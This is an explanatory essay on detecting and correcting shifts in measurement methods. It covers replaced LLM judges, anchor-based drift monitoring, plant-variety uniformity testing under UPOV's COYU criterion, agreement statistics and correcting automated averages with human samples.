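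Which standard is right depends partly on who is judging the code. A user who only wants the crash to stop may be happy with clumsy code that passes the tests. A maintainer also has to consider whether other people can understand the code and whether it fits the rest of the project, since somebody will have to look after it for years. Maintainers' judgements vary between projects, so one may accept a change that another would reject. But when people claim that AI can take over a programmer's work, they mean something much closer to writing code a maintainer would accept.

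The coding company Cognition adopted that criterion in FrontierCode 2.0, which it launched in October 2026. The benchmark grades AI-written changes by whether a project's maintainer would merge them into the code. In Anthropic's comparison the following month, its model Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 49.1%. That score can't be compared with an old SWE-bench score to measure progress, because the two benchmarks use different problems and define success differently. FrontierCode's grades will also need to be checked against maintainers' actual decisions, because the benchmark may wrongly predict what they would merge.

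## How can one tell that the measurement moved and not the thing measured?

If an AI assistant's average score falls from 8 to 7, its answers may have got worse, or the judge that grades them may have become stricter. To find out which, a company can have the new judge rescore answers the old judge has already scored. The answers are the same, so any consistent difference comes from the judge.

School testing also uses this design. The National Assessment of Educational Progress tests American pupils, and trained people score the written answers. According to NCES, the federal statistics centre responsible for the programme, current scorers also rescore stored answers from an earlier assessment, which it calls "trend scoring". The old and new scores should agree about as often as two scorers did in the earlier assessment. NCES allows a gap of 8% for two- and three-point questions and 10%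 for those with four to six points.

The choice of which stored cases to re-score can make scoring appear to shift when it hasn't. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) shows that both the agreement rate and a standard test for a difference in averages can mislead, whether the scorers are people or software. Suppose 100 of 1,000 essays deserve to pass, and a scorer makes random mistakes on 10% of essays. She passes 180 of them, though half of those should have failed. An equally accurate colleague then re-marks 100 essays that she passed and 100 that she failed. He will pass about 50 of the first group and 11 of the second, so the pass rate in the sample falls from 50% to about 30%, although neither scorer is stricter. Weighting the two groups by their real sizes gives a pass rate of 18% for both scorers. Even then, the usual significance tests may not be reliable.

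### Three ways a judge can change

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, used fixed cases to study what happens when a new version of an LLM judge replaces the old one. They describe a judge as a function that turns a case x into a score:

score(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here z(x) stands for the judge's assessments of the case on separate criteria, such as soundness, evidence and novelty. The weights w determine how much each criterion counts, and b is a constant added to every total. The function g converts the total into the reported score. A new version can differ in any of these parts.

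Suppose a judge scores research proposals only on soundness and novelty, weighted equally. The table compares this judge with three possible replacements. One adds a point to every total, another gives novelty 80% of the weight, and the third converts all these totals to 7.

| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old judge | Adds a point | Favours novelty | Flat scale |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
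| A | 8 | 4 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 4.8 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 5.8 | 7 |

Adding a point to every score shifts the scale but leaves the proposals in the same order, so the company can recalibrate by subtracting the point.

Favouring novelty moves Proposal A from joint first to last, although the average score rises by only 0.1. A and B both had a 6 and now have 4.8 and 7.2, so no formula applied to the old scores alone can reproduce the new ones. The company therefore has to rescore the old proposals with the new judge or keep using the old judge.

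The judge with the flat scale no longer distinguishes between proposals. Recalibration can't restore differences that its scores don't contain, so the company should withhold the judge.

### What happened to three real judges

Zhang and Yang assembled 348 research proposals based on machine-learning papers submitted to conferences between 2022 and 2026. Human reviewers had rated their soundness. An anchor set of 48 contained 12 clean proposals, 12 with known flaws and 24 ordinary ones. The other 300 formed a wider pool.

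The study tested two successive versions of each of three open-weight models. Anyone can download and keep these models, so neither version could change during the study. The table gives shifts and gaps in standard deviations.

| | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift on the anchors | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
| Average shift on the pool | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
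| Gap between clean and flawed anchors | From 1.88 to 3.17 | From 1.00 to 3.92 | From 0.73 to 0.24 |
| Share of the top 30% replaced | 37% | 39% | 59% |

Zhang and Yang set out to test the common assumption that newer judges are harsher. Qwen's shift is enough to refute it as a general rule, and is also the closest of the three to a simple change of zero point.

Gemma's average shift outside the anchors is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the pool runs from 0.03 more lenient to 0.26 stricter. The average is small, but the new version scored the weakest third of the proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than the old one did, and the strongest third 0.43 higher.

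This change of order may well be an improvement. The new Gemma's scores correlated at 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. A company that wants the most accurate ratings should probably adopt the new Gemma, but it can't compare those ratings with last year's unless it rescores last year's proposals.

The new Mistral gave 93% of the 300 proposals the same score. At most 21 could have scored higher, so the tie-breaking rule filled at least 69 of the 90 places in the top 30%. Choosing 90 proposals at random would have replaced about 70% of the old selection, not much more than the 59% that changed.

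Some of this turnover would have occurred without a new version, because the judges' scores vary between runs. When the old Mistral scored the pool twice, 38% of its top 30% changed. Switching versions raised turnover above the average for two runs of the same version by about 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Mistral's total turnover in this later comparison was only about 34%, so the 59% figure depends heavily on how the selection is made.

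The new Mistral was still reading the proposals. Its explanations were specific to each one, and when it only had to list defects, it found more in the flawed anchors than in the clean ones. The old version had not. The new version failed when it had to turn its reading into a score. Rewording the same instructions reduced the share of anchors given the most common score from 90% to 65%. On 48 pieces of code, the new version was much more lenient than the old one, but its scores didn't collapse onto a single value. A company therefore has to test the model together with its prompt, on the kind of case it will score.

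### More facts and better averages

A newer model may score a proposal differently because it has more information. For example, its training data might include the paper published from that proposal. The two versions could then be applying the same criteria to different information, in which case giving them the same facts should bring their scores closer together.

Zhang and Yang tried this with Qwen and Gemma on 128 proposals. A third model extracted about six plain facts from each proposal, such as which datasets the researchers planned to use, and both versions received the same list. The gap between them shrank by only 0.06 standard deviations, and the data rule out an effect of 0.14 or more. Lists of general facts, with nothing specific to the proposal, shrank the gap by 0.17 for Qwen and 0.11 for Gemma. The small effect of the extracted facts therefore seems to come from adding a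 list to the prompt, whatever the list contains.

This suggests that the versions differ in how they evaluate a proposal, and that missing background facts are not the main cause. But the facts covered only about 5% of the defects that reviewers identified, because the researchers had deliberately kept evaluation out of them. A separate list of defects covered 29% and seemed to narrow Qwen's gap, but a planned repeat with Mistral found no effect. Facts chosen by experts might work better, but the study did not test them.

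Correcting the average shift with a straight-line conversion from old scores to new ones also had limited success. For Qwen, a line fitted on at least 40 proposals from the pool typically removed about three-quarters of the shift. Even with a line fitted to the whole pool, the standard deviation of the differences between the versions on individual proposals fell only from 1.14 points to 1.06 for Qwen and from 1.33 to 1.29 for Gemma.

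Much of the remaining difference between the two Qwen versions' scores may be noise. When both versions scored the pool again, the new differences had a correlation of only 0.25 with the first ones. For Gemma the correlation was 0.81, so its two versions really do score particular proposals differently.

### An audit of about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang propose that a company check a new judge on the anchors before using it for anything important. The audit takes about 200 calls to the models and asks three questions in order:

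1. Has the scale collapsed? If more than half the anchors receive the same score, or the gap between clean and flawed ones is below 0.30 standard deviations, withhold the judge.
2. Has the order changed? Each version scores the anchors more than once. If the two versions agree with each other less than each agrees with itself, rescore the old cases or keep the old judge.
3. Do the versions disagree about whether more than 10% of the anchors pass? If so, recalibrate.

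The thresholds were set after some of the data had been seen, so they were then tested on two new pairs of models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, and the two disagreed about passing 12.5% of the anchors, which called for recalibration. On 220 proposals from the pool, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations and the disagreement was 33%, which recalibration reduced to 19%. The second pair, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shifted 0.42 standard deviations toward leniency and also called for recalibration.

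These trials used only the thresholds from the first and third questions. The GPT pair narrowly fails the second. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement about order, was 0.85 between the versions, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 when each version scored the anchors again. The three open-weight pairs also fail it. If applied strictly, the audit would have required rescoring, or keeping the old judge, for every replacement where Zhang and Yang report this comparison. That is probably too cautious for a company that only follows an average, but a company that awards grants to the top 30% needs to know if the order changes.

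The anchors also overstated Gemma's average shift and understated GPT's. They are useful for detecting a problem, but measuring the size of the shift requires cases like those the judge will normally score.

An audit that measures only accuracy can miss such changes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared Qwen3 judges of increasing size and successive MiniMax releases. Across four datasets with reference labels, only the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next brought a robust gain in accuracy. None of the newer MiniMax releases was measurably more accurate than the one before. But two judges that are each correct on 80% of cases can disagree on up to 40% of them, so equal accuracy doesn't make them interchangeable.

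When a judge is replaced and a score changes, it can be hard to tell why. Yang and colleagues call this "evaluator-replacement ambiguity." The software around the judge can add to the difficulty. In one experiment, two judges debated before reaching a verdict, and the program recorded a vote for answer A whenever it couldn't interpret a judge's first reply. Because the researchers hadn't saved the raw replies, they couldn't tell how much of the change in accuracy came from the debate and how much from this rule.

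### The same essays, 133 points lower

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on the exam's scale from 0 to 1,000. The study included five cases in which a later model replaced an earlier one, and each replacement shifted the average score by 19 to 133 points. The largest drop came when Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a school had made this switch in the middle of a year, its pupils' writing would have appeared to decline by 133 points.

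Scoring 20 essays with both versions would usually detect four of the five shifts. Detecting the 19-point shift would take about 100. On average, recalibrating on 100 essays with human scores removed almost all of the false decline.

Recalibration did much less for individual pupils. With a pass mark of 600, an uncorrected Amazon model wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. After recalibration, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter were still misclassified. Some of these cases may be due to errors in the human scores, which came from online practice platforms.

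An old judge can also become unavailable. During the study, the platform stopped serving Claude Sonnet 4 after it had scored the Portuguese essays but before it could score the English ones. A company that rents a model may likewise lose the old version before it discovers a problem with the new one, so it should score its anchors with the old version while it still can.

### Watching the product and the judge together

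An audit works if the company knows the judge is about to change. But a provider may alter a model without telling its customers, and the company's own product may change at the same time. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) proposes running two tests in parallel.

The live test tracks the quality of new answers. In the main set-up, a cheap judge scores every answer and a stronger, more expensive judge scores 30% of them. The test raises an alarm if quality seems to have fallen in any category of question.

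The anchor test monitors the stronger judge. It uses 200 stored answers with fixed human ratings, and the judge rescores one of them after every five live answers. The test raises an alarm if the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings drifts from its starting value. A decline in the product cannot cause this change, because the stored answers stay the same.

Suppose live answers normally average 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the judge's scores for the anchors normally match the human ratings. There are four combinations:

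| Live average | Judge minus people on the anchors | Alarms | Interpretation |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.00 | Neither | No sign of a change |
| 0.70 | 0.00 | Live only | The product has probably got worse |
| 0.80 | −0.10 | Anchors only | The judge is stricter, and a better product may be hiding it |
| 0.70 | −0.10 | Both | The judge is stricter, which could explain the whole fall |

Harder questions from users can also set off the live alarm, so that alarm alone doesn't prove the product got worse. Under Li's rule, when both alarms sound, the team attributes them to the judge if the anchor alarm comes first or follows the live alarm within a set number of live answers. The product may have declined too, but the team can't trust the live scores until it has corrected the judge.

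### Checking after every score

When nothing has changed, a conventional test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time if it is checked once, and more often if it is checked repeatedly. Li applied a conventional test after every new anchor score, and it gave a false alarm in 75% of the simulated runs in which nothing changed.

Li's own tests avoid this with a betting scheme. An imaginary account starts with a value of 1 and bets that the judge has become stricter. Each time the judge scores an anchor, the account is multiplied by:

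1 + stake × (starting gap − current gap)

The test first converts the gaps to a scale from 0 to 1, and it sets each stake before the next score is known. A second account tracks bets that the judge has become more lenient. If the judge hasn't changed, neither bet has an advantage, so the expected value of each account stays at 1. By a theorem of Jean Ville, the chance that a given account will *ever* reach 100 is then at most 1%.

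The team can therefore check the results after every score and stop whenever it likes, and the limit on false alarms still applies. There are ten accounts, one for each direction of the five qualities being scored, so the total chance of a false anchor alarm is at most 10%.

This protection makes detection slower. Suppose the stake is 1 and every anchor comes out 0.1 below the starting gap. The account then grows by 10% with each anchor and passes 100 after 49 anchors. With one anchor for every five live answers, that takes about 245 live answers.

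Li tested the method on AI assistants' answers from the HelpSteer2 dataset and on summaries of online posts from the TL;DR dataset. Each simulated run had 1,200 answers, and any change came after the first 300. The table shows how many of 60 runs ended in the right verdict when the rule waited up to 300 answers for the anchor alarm.

| What changed | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 58 | 58 |
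| The product | 41 | 56 |
| The judge, to a more lenient version | 60 | 50 |
| The judge, through stricter instructions | 57 | 60 |
| Both, with stricter instructions for the judge | 53 | 60 |

The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed changes. On HelpSteer2, the monitor missed 17 of the 60 declines in the product and wrongly attributed two others to the judge. The result for the lenient version is less impressive than it looks, because the live test reacts only to falling scores and a more lenient judge could not have triggered it. The stricter instructions are the real test of whether the method can distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the product.

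The method also needs enough anchors. In an experiment on HelpSteer2 with an artificially stricter judge, the monitor with 200 anchors never misclassified the change in the judge as a change in the product. With only 50 anchors, and one scored after every 20 answers, it made that error in 98 of 120 runs, because the live alarm went off long before the anchor test had enough evidence.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that violates its policies. When automatic monitoring raises an alert, a language model labels the same sample again, and experts check the items that influenced the estimate most.

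The expert check matters because forbidden content is rare. Suppose one view in 1,000 is of forbidden content, and the model finds all of it but also wrongly flags one harmless view in 1,000. The measured rate is then about two in 1,000. If the model starts wrongly flagging two harmless views in 1,000, the measured rate rises by half, to about three in 1,000, even though users see the same content. Running the changed model again would probably repeat the error, but an expert could spot it.

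### When the anchors grow old

Anchors are useful only while people still accept their labels. Li concedes that if people's standard changes, anchors can show that the judge's ratings differ from the labels, but not which of the two has departed from the right standard.

For example, the eye specialists diagnosed plus disease more readily in 2016 than in 2007. If a hospital had kept its 2007 labels but updated its software to match the doctors of 2016, the anchor test would have flagged the software even though it followed current practice. If the hospital had not updated the software, the test would have flagged nothing, even though the doctors now disagreed with both the software and the labels.

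To find out whether the software or the specialists' standard has changed, the hospital needs current specialists to relabel the old photographs without seeing the earlier labels. Suppose the old labels and the old software both found disease in 60 of 200 photographs, and the new software finds it in 76. If current specialists find disease in the same 60, their standard has held and the software has departed from it. If they choose the same 76 as the new software, the software has followed a change in their standard. The hospital has to compare individual photographs as well as totals.

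The hospital can then refresh its anchors by adopting the new labels. This makes the monitor useful again, but rates recorded before and after the change are no longer directly comparable. If the refreshed labels put 38% of the photographs in the disease category instead of 30%, and the hospital adjusts its software to match, the recorded rate of disease will probably jump on the day of the change. Small refreshes are harder to notice. If four of them each raised the rate by two percentage points, a monitor that always used the latest labels might never flag the total rise of eight points.

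Keeping every set of labels prevents this. The hospital can score the same photographs against the old and new labels and publish both rates during an overlap period. It may also need to add recent photographs if new cameras produce images unlike the old ones, but it should keep the original photographs so that new results can be compared with earlier ones.

Rescoring old cases can repair the record more thoroughly. Dobi and colleagues keep numbered versions of Pinterest's policies and periodically apply new labels to earlier content so that the figures remain comparable. Sometimes an institution has to accept a break in the record. When the American school assessment moved its writing test to computers in 2011, NCES reported that the scores could not be compared with those from earlier years because they were no longer on the same scale.

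### Stored slides and living plants

A liver clinic can build an anchor set from old biopsies, but it should keep both the digital images and the glass slides. Rescoring an old image tests only the software, while rescanning the slide also tests the scanner. If the new software gives the old image its original fibrosis stage but gives the new scan a different one, the scanner may have changed or the slide may have faded. The set should include plenty of biopsies near the boundaries between stages.

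Plant varieties are less convenient anchors because an office has to grow them again. A bean variety may have longer pods one year because the summer was wet. Photographs from earlier trials avoid this problem, and the office can use them to check whether new software measures the same pods differently.

The office can also grow some well-known varieties beside the candidates and measure their pods with both a ruler and the camera. If both show longer pods than in previous years, the weather is the likely cause. If only the camera does, the examiner should check the lighting, the scale and the software before assigning any notes. Some of these varieties should have bent pods, because their measured length depends on how the software defines length.

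## How is a new method checked against past decisions?

An institution that replaces a measuring method usually has records of past cases, so it can run the new method on them and count the decisions that change. A low count is reassuring only if the old method was sound, because a new method that agrees with a faulty one will repeat its faults.

UPOV has had this problem with uniformity, the second requirement of DUS testing. In 2008 statisticians reported a bias in the calculation that many offices use, and UPOV's members were still replacing that calculation in 2026.

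### A limit on variation between plants

The plants of a variety are never identical, especially in cross-pollinated crops such as ryegrass. UPOV's rule is that a candidate's variation "should not significantly exceed" the variation in comparable varieties that are already known. The Combined-Over-Years Uniformity criterion, or COYU, turns this into a number. UPOV's *The Combined-Over-Years Uniformity Criterion (COYU)* (2020) sets out the steps, which examiners repeat for each measured characteristic:

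1. In each year, calculate the standard deviation of the plants in each plot, and average it over the variety's plots.
2. Add 1 and take the natural logarithm, which makes the figures easier to analyse.
3. Estimate how variation depends on the average measurement, since larger plants often vary more, and adjust each variety's figure for this.
4. Average the adjusted figures over two or three years, and compare the candidate's average with a limit.

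In the old version of the method, the limit is:

limit = S + t × √(V × (1/k + 1/(R × k)))

S is the average adjusted figure for the comparable varieties, and V is the variance of those figures within years. k is the number of years, and R is the number of comparable varieties. The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on a probability level the office chooses. This level is meant to be the chance of failing a candidate that is really as uniform as the comparable varieties. A lower level gives a larger t, a higher limit and fewer rejections.

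UPOV's example uses the date when ryegrass plants produce ears. With 11 comparable varieties over three years, S is 2.15 and V is 0.0202. A level of 0.002 gives a t of 3.118 and a limit of 2.42. The candidate's figure was 2.19, which is below the limit, so it passed. Converted back from logarithms, the limit is a standard deviation of about 10 days. The standard deviation was 7.6 days for the comparable varieties and 7.9 days for the candidate.

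### Why the old limit was too strict

The bias comes from the third step. The old method ranks the comparable varieties by their average measurement and smooths their figures with a moving average. Each variety's expected figure is the mean of nine figures, its own and those of the four varieties on each side of it in the ranking.

Each comparable variety therefore pulls its expected figure towards itself. If the figures vary randomly with variance σ², the variance left after the adjustment is about 8/9 of σ². A candidate does not affect the moving average, so the variance of its distance from the expected figure is σ² plus the variance of the average, about σ²/9. The total is 10/9 of σ², or 1.25 times the variance that the old method uses to set the limit. Near the ends of the ranking, where the average may include only three varieties, the ratio rises to 1.5. UPOV's *Some Consequences of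 Reducing the Number of Plants Observed in the Assessment* (2008) gives a range of 1.24 to 1.5.

The limit was therefore too close to the average. Kristensen and Roberts (2010), in *Alternative Methods to COYU for the Assessment of Uniformity*, simulated candidates that were exactly as uniform as the comparable varieties. The old method should have rejected 5% of them at a level of 0.05, but it rejected between 10.8% and 12.3%. Offices compensated by using very low levels, commonly 0.001.

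The new method replaces the moving average with a cubic smoothing spline, a flexible curve whose bends the user can restrict. It also calculates a separate limit for each candidate, allowing for the curve's uncertainty at that candidate's average measurement. In the simulations in UPOV's *Method of Calculation of COYU* (2013), the recommended version rejected 4.5% to 5.4% of candidates at a level of 0.05 when variation rose steadily with size or did not depend on it. The rate reached 7.6% when the relation was wave-shaped, a pattern the curve could not follow closely.

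### Choosing levels that reproduce old decisions

An office that switched to the new method but kept the 0.001 level would reject fewer candidates than before. The 2013 paper therefore advised offices to compare the methods on historical data before choosing a level. It suggested that a level of 0.01 might give a limit close to the old one, based on a small example with two candidates.

A larger exercise, described in UPOV's *Method of Calculation of COYU* (2017), gave a different answer. It compared p-values, because so few varieties fail COYU that counting rejections would have been a very coarse comparison. A candidate's p-value is the significance level at which it would just fail, so it shows how close the candidate came to the limit even if it passed. The British statisticians who ran the exercise fitted a curve relating the new p-values to the old ones, then read off the new value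 that corresponded to an old value of 0.001.

| Data | Tests compared | New level matching the old 0.001 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All data | 1,756 | 0.0029 | 0.0026–0.0032 |
| Danish oilseed rape | 1,269 | 0.0028 | 0.0026–0.0032 |
| British ryegrass | 185 | 0.0027 | 0.0024–0.0032 |
| British oilseed rape | 137 | 0.0034 | 0.0029–0.0039 |
| British peas | 92 | 0.0026 | 0.0022–0.0030 |
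| Slovak red fescue | 51 | 0.0022 | 0.0018–0.0027 |
| Finnish crops | 15 | 0.0063 | 0.0045–0.0088 |

UPOV's draft guidance recommends 0.003 in place of 0.001. Some offices also use a stricter limit to accept very uniform candidates after the second year of a three-year test. For that decision, 0.02 replaces 0.01.

Danish oilseed rape supplied 72% of the tests, so the overall match mainly reflects that crop. A level of 0.003 would be slightly stricter than past practice for Slovak red fescue and more lenient for the Finnish crops, though the Finnish comparison is based on only 15 tests.

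The exercise also left out every candidate whose average measurement lay outside the range of the comparable varieties. Such cases made up 2% of the Danish oilseed rape data, 13% of the British ryegrass data and 20% of the Slovak data. The two methods can differ greatly here, because the old one extends its trend as a flat line and the new one continues the slope with a growing margin for error. In one of UPOV's examples, a candidate that produced ears much earlier than the others was allowed a standard deviation more than three times the limit for a typical candidate.

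Past decisions are a poor guide for these candidates, because the old software did not routinely flag them. UPOV's *The Combined-Over-Years Uniformity Criterion (COYU)* (2022) records a recommendation that crop experts confirm the result in such cases, whichever method the office uses.

### Running the old and new methods together

In 2022, British experts compared the methods on historical data for ryegrass, peas, onions, swedes and oilseed rape. The methods led to different decisions in only a few cases, all of them marginal. Vernon, Roberts and colleagues (2026) report in *United Kingdom Software Innovations* that the country's test centres had since run both methods on new trials for two years and discussed each case where the decisions differed. The new method was due to become standard in British protocols "very soon", and to apply only to new candidates.

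*Comparison of COY U Method* (Philibert and Lafaillette, 2026), from France's GEVES, applied both methods to cocksfoot, tall fescue, lucerne and festulolium, keeping the old levels of 0.01 and 0.001 for both. No decision changed, but when the study matched p-values between the methods, an old value of 0.001 corresponded to about 0.004 under the new method overall, and to between 0.001 and 0.005 for individual species.

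These two results are compatible because so few candidates come near the limit. If the old method wrongly fails three uniform candidates in 1,000 and the new one fails one, an office would expect one changed decision in 500 tests and would have a 37% chance of seeing none. The French result shows that the choice of level rarely matters in a single trial, but the 0.001 level may still differ in strictness between the two methods. GEVES plans to run both methods in parallel and set levels for each species. UPOV recorded in June 2026 that its working party had discussed setting levels by crop and that the United Kingdom had offered a larger data set.

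*Comparison of Software for COYD, U* (Lafaillette and Philibert, 2026), presented at the same meeting, reported that offices could get different decisions even when they all used the old method. It compared British, French and Chinese programs on nine candidate varieties of tall fescue. The programs produced similar figures for the candidates but different limits, and the Chinese program set the lowest limit on all 11 characteristics. For flower-head emergence time, the limit on the standard deviation was about 4.4 in the Chinese program, 5.3 in the British one and 6.5 in the French one.

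Lafaillette and Philibert report that the British and French programs led to the same decisions, with two candidates judged not uniform, while the Chinese program led to different ones. Their figures do not fully support the agreement between the British and French programs. For the emergence of the flower heads, one candidate's British score of 2.11 was over the limit of 1.83, but its French score of 1.99 was under the limit of 2.02. The comparison used data from a 2021 exercise and an earlier version of the Chinese software, and France intends to investigate the differences. Until it does, matching past decisions may mean something different for each office, depending on which program was used to make those decisions.

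### Keeping the number or keeping the strictness

With the new calculation, UPOV could not keep both the level of 0.001 and the strictness that level had produced in practice. In the ryegrass example, t is 3.39 at a level of 0.001 and 2.96 at 0.003, so keeping 0.001 would have made the allowed margin above the average about 14% wider.

This would also have changed which candidates pass. The British ryegrass data covered 30 characteristics. If these were independent, a candidate exactly as uniform as the comparable varieties would have a 3% chance of failing at least one of them at a level of 0.001, and almost a 9% chance at 0.003.

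UPOV recommends changing the written number so that the operational criterion stays roughly the same, which is the reverse of criterion drift. This treats breeders who apply in different years alike. It also protects later decisions, because accepted varieties become comparable varieties for later candidates. If an office accepted varieties that were more variable, the averages used to judge those candidates would rise too.

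Past acceptance of the old method's results is some reason to preserve them. The people who used the method had seen its results, and in 2009 UPOV's working party considered them acceptable, although it still wanted a correction. The reason would be stronger if someone had deliberately chosen a rejection rate of 0.003 for uniform candidates. But the old strictness was partly an accidental result of the arithmetic, and nobody had compared the harm of rejecting three uniform candidates in 1,000 with the harm of rejecting one.

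### Plotting the differences

COYU produces p-values that statisticians can match. Most measurements need simpler checks, and the most common is to plot the old readings against the new ones and calculate a correlation. Bland and Altman (1986) explained in *Statistical Methods for Assessing Agreement Between Two Methods of Clinical Measurement* that a high correlation does not show that two methods agree. For example, a ruler that doubles every length correlates perfectly with an accurate one, even though their readings differ.

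They proposed plotting the difference between the two readings of each case against their average. If the differences are roughly normal, about 95% of them fall within the "limits of agreement":

average difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

In their example, 17 people blew into two kinds of meter that measure how fast a person can breathe out. The correlation was 0.94 and the average difference was only 2 litres per minute, but the limits of agreement ran from about −80 to +76 litres per minute. A doctor who switched meters could see a patient's reading change by 70 litres per minute with no change in the patient's lungs.

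On such a plot, the bean varieties with bent pods would stand out from those with straight pods, but the examiner would not see why unless they marked the points by pod shape.

A difference plot also cannot show which method is right or whether a disagreement matters. A gap of 5 mm is harmless in the middle of a note but changes the result at its edge, so an office still needs a reclassification table.

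### Comparing the program with a spare expert

When experts disagreed with each other in their past decisions, a program can't reasonably be expected to match them perfectly. A common solution is to require that it agree with the experts about as well as they agree among themselves, as the European regulator did for liver biopsies.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) developed this idea for language models in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The test needs at least three human annotators and a set of items, often 50 to 100. The researcher sets aside each annotator in turn and checks, for each item, whether the model or that person agrees more closely with the remaining annotators. Ties count in favour of both.

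Because the model is cheaper than a human annotator, the test allows it to do somewhat worse. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 when the annotators are experts and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. The model counts as beating an annotator if the data rule out a deficit as large as the margin, and it passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

Suppose that on 78 of 100 items the model is at least as close to an expert's colleagues as the expert is, and that on 85 the expert is at least as close as the model. The model trails by seven percentage points, but a one-sided test rules out a deficit of 20 points (p is about 0.02). The model would therefore count as beating the expert, even though the expert was closer to the colleagues more often.

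This may be a sensible trade-off for labelling thousands of tweets, but the choice of margin is a value judgement that can't be seen in the p-value. A pass supports replacing only one annotator in a group, while many institutions want to replace the whole group. If the human annotators share a bias, a model that copies it will pass. And if they disagree about nearly everything, the test is easy to pass.

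### Reviewing only the disagreements

Checking every past decision again is expensive, so institutions often ask a panel to review only the cases where the old and new methods differ. The British test centres compare the two versions of COYU this way. Such a review shows what is changing but is a poor way to estimate accuracy. Hadgu (1996) criticised the practice in medical testing in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*.

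Suppose two methods each get 900 of 1,000 cases right. They make the same mistake on 60 cases, and each makes 40 mistakes that the other doesn't.

| | Cases | What the panel does | Counted as correct for the new method |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Both right | 860 | No review | 860 |
| Both wrong | 60 | No review | 60 |
| Only the new method right | 40 | Sides with the new method | 40 |
| Only the old method right | 40 | Sides with the old method | 0 |

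The new method appears to be 96% accurate but is really 90% accurate. The panel made no mistakes, but it reviewed only the 80 cases where the two methods disagreed. It never saw the 60 cases that both methods got wrong, so these were counted as correct. A panel that tossed a coin would have produced about the same 96%, since it would have sided with the new method in about half of the disagreements.

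The solution is for the panel to review a random sample of the agreed cases as well. If it reviewed 100 of those 920, it would expect to find six or seven shared errors and could estimate the total. For COYU, crop experts would review some of the varieties that both versions pass and any that both reject.

### Correcting an average

A small random sample of human judgements can also correct an automated average, even if the program has a strong bias. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed a general form of this in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. For an average, it is:

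corrected average = program's average on all cases + average of (human score − program's score) on the sample

Suppose an LLM judge passes 41% of 10,000 answers. People grade a random sample of 400 and pass 30%, while the judge passes 40% of the same sample. The judge's pass rate on the sample is 10 points higher than the human one, so the corrected pass rate for all 10,000 answers is 41 − 10, or 31%. If the judge and the people disagree on 14% of the sample, the 95% margin of error is about 3.7 percentage points, compared with 4.5 points using the 400 human grades alone. Using the judge's scores therefore reduces the margin of error about as much as adding 200 human grades would.

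The saving depends on how accurate the judge is. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the human labels needed by more than half. Developers of the strongest models are the most likely to face this limit, because they may have no better model to use as a judge.

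The correction also fixes only the average. Many individual verdicts may still be wrong, as with the recalibrated essay scores, so a company can use the corrected figure to report overall quality but not to decide whether to show a user a particular answer.

Ranking systems requires even more precision. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that automatic rankings of language models agreed much less with human rankings when the models performed similarly. If a judge's preference for one model's style adds three points to that model's pass rate, the judge will still rank a model with a 70% pass rate above one with 50%, but it can reverse the order of models at 61% and 60%. Clarke and Dietz had found the same weakness in rankings of the best search systems.

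Correcting each score would not show which of the two models ranks higher either. With 400 human grades per model, the margin of error on the difference between their scores would be about five points.

### When past practice is the wrong target

All these methods aim to match human decisions. Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) rejected that aim in *An Algorithmic Approach to Reducing Unexplained Pain Disparities in Underserved Populations*, a study of knee osteoarthritis. Radiologists grade the severity of the disease on X-rays from 0 to 4, on a scale that British researchers published in 1957. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients whose X-rays have the same grade. The additional pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or from something in the knee that the grade doesn't measure.

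To test the second explanation, Pierson and colleagues used X-rays from more than 4,000 people to train a neural network to predict how much pain patients reported. A network trained to reproduce radiologists' grades could not have tested it, because it would have learned to miss whatever the radiologists missed. The researchers then measured how much of the racial gap in pain remained among patients with the same severity score.

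The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the gap in reported pain between Black patients and other patients (95% confidence interval 3% to 16%). The network's score accounted for 43%, or 4.7 times as much (3.2 to 11.8 times). If Black patients reported 10 more points of pain on average, adjusting for the radiologists' grades would leave a gap of 9.1 points, and adjusting for the network's score would leave 5.7. The results were similar for patients with lower incomes and less education. Adjusting for the network's score reduced the gaps less when the researchers trained the network on less diverse groups of patients.

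This network would look worse on the usual tests the more it improved on the radiologists. A difference plot would show wide limits of agreement, and a panel of radiologists reviewing the disagreements would probably have sided with the old grades. The pain reports were evidence that did not depend on the radiologists' opinion.

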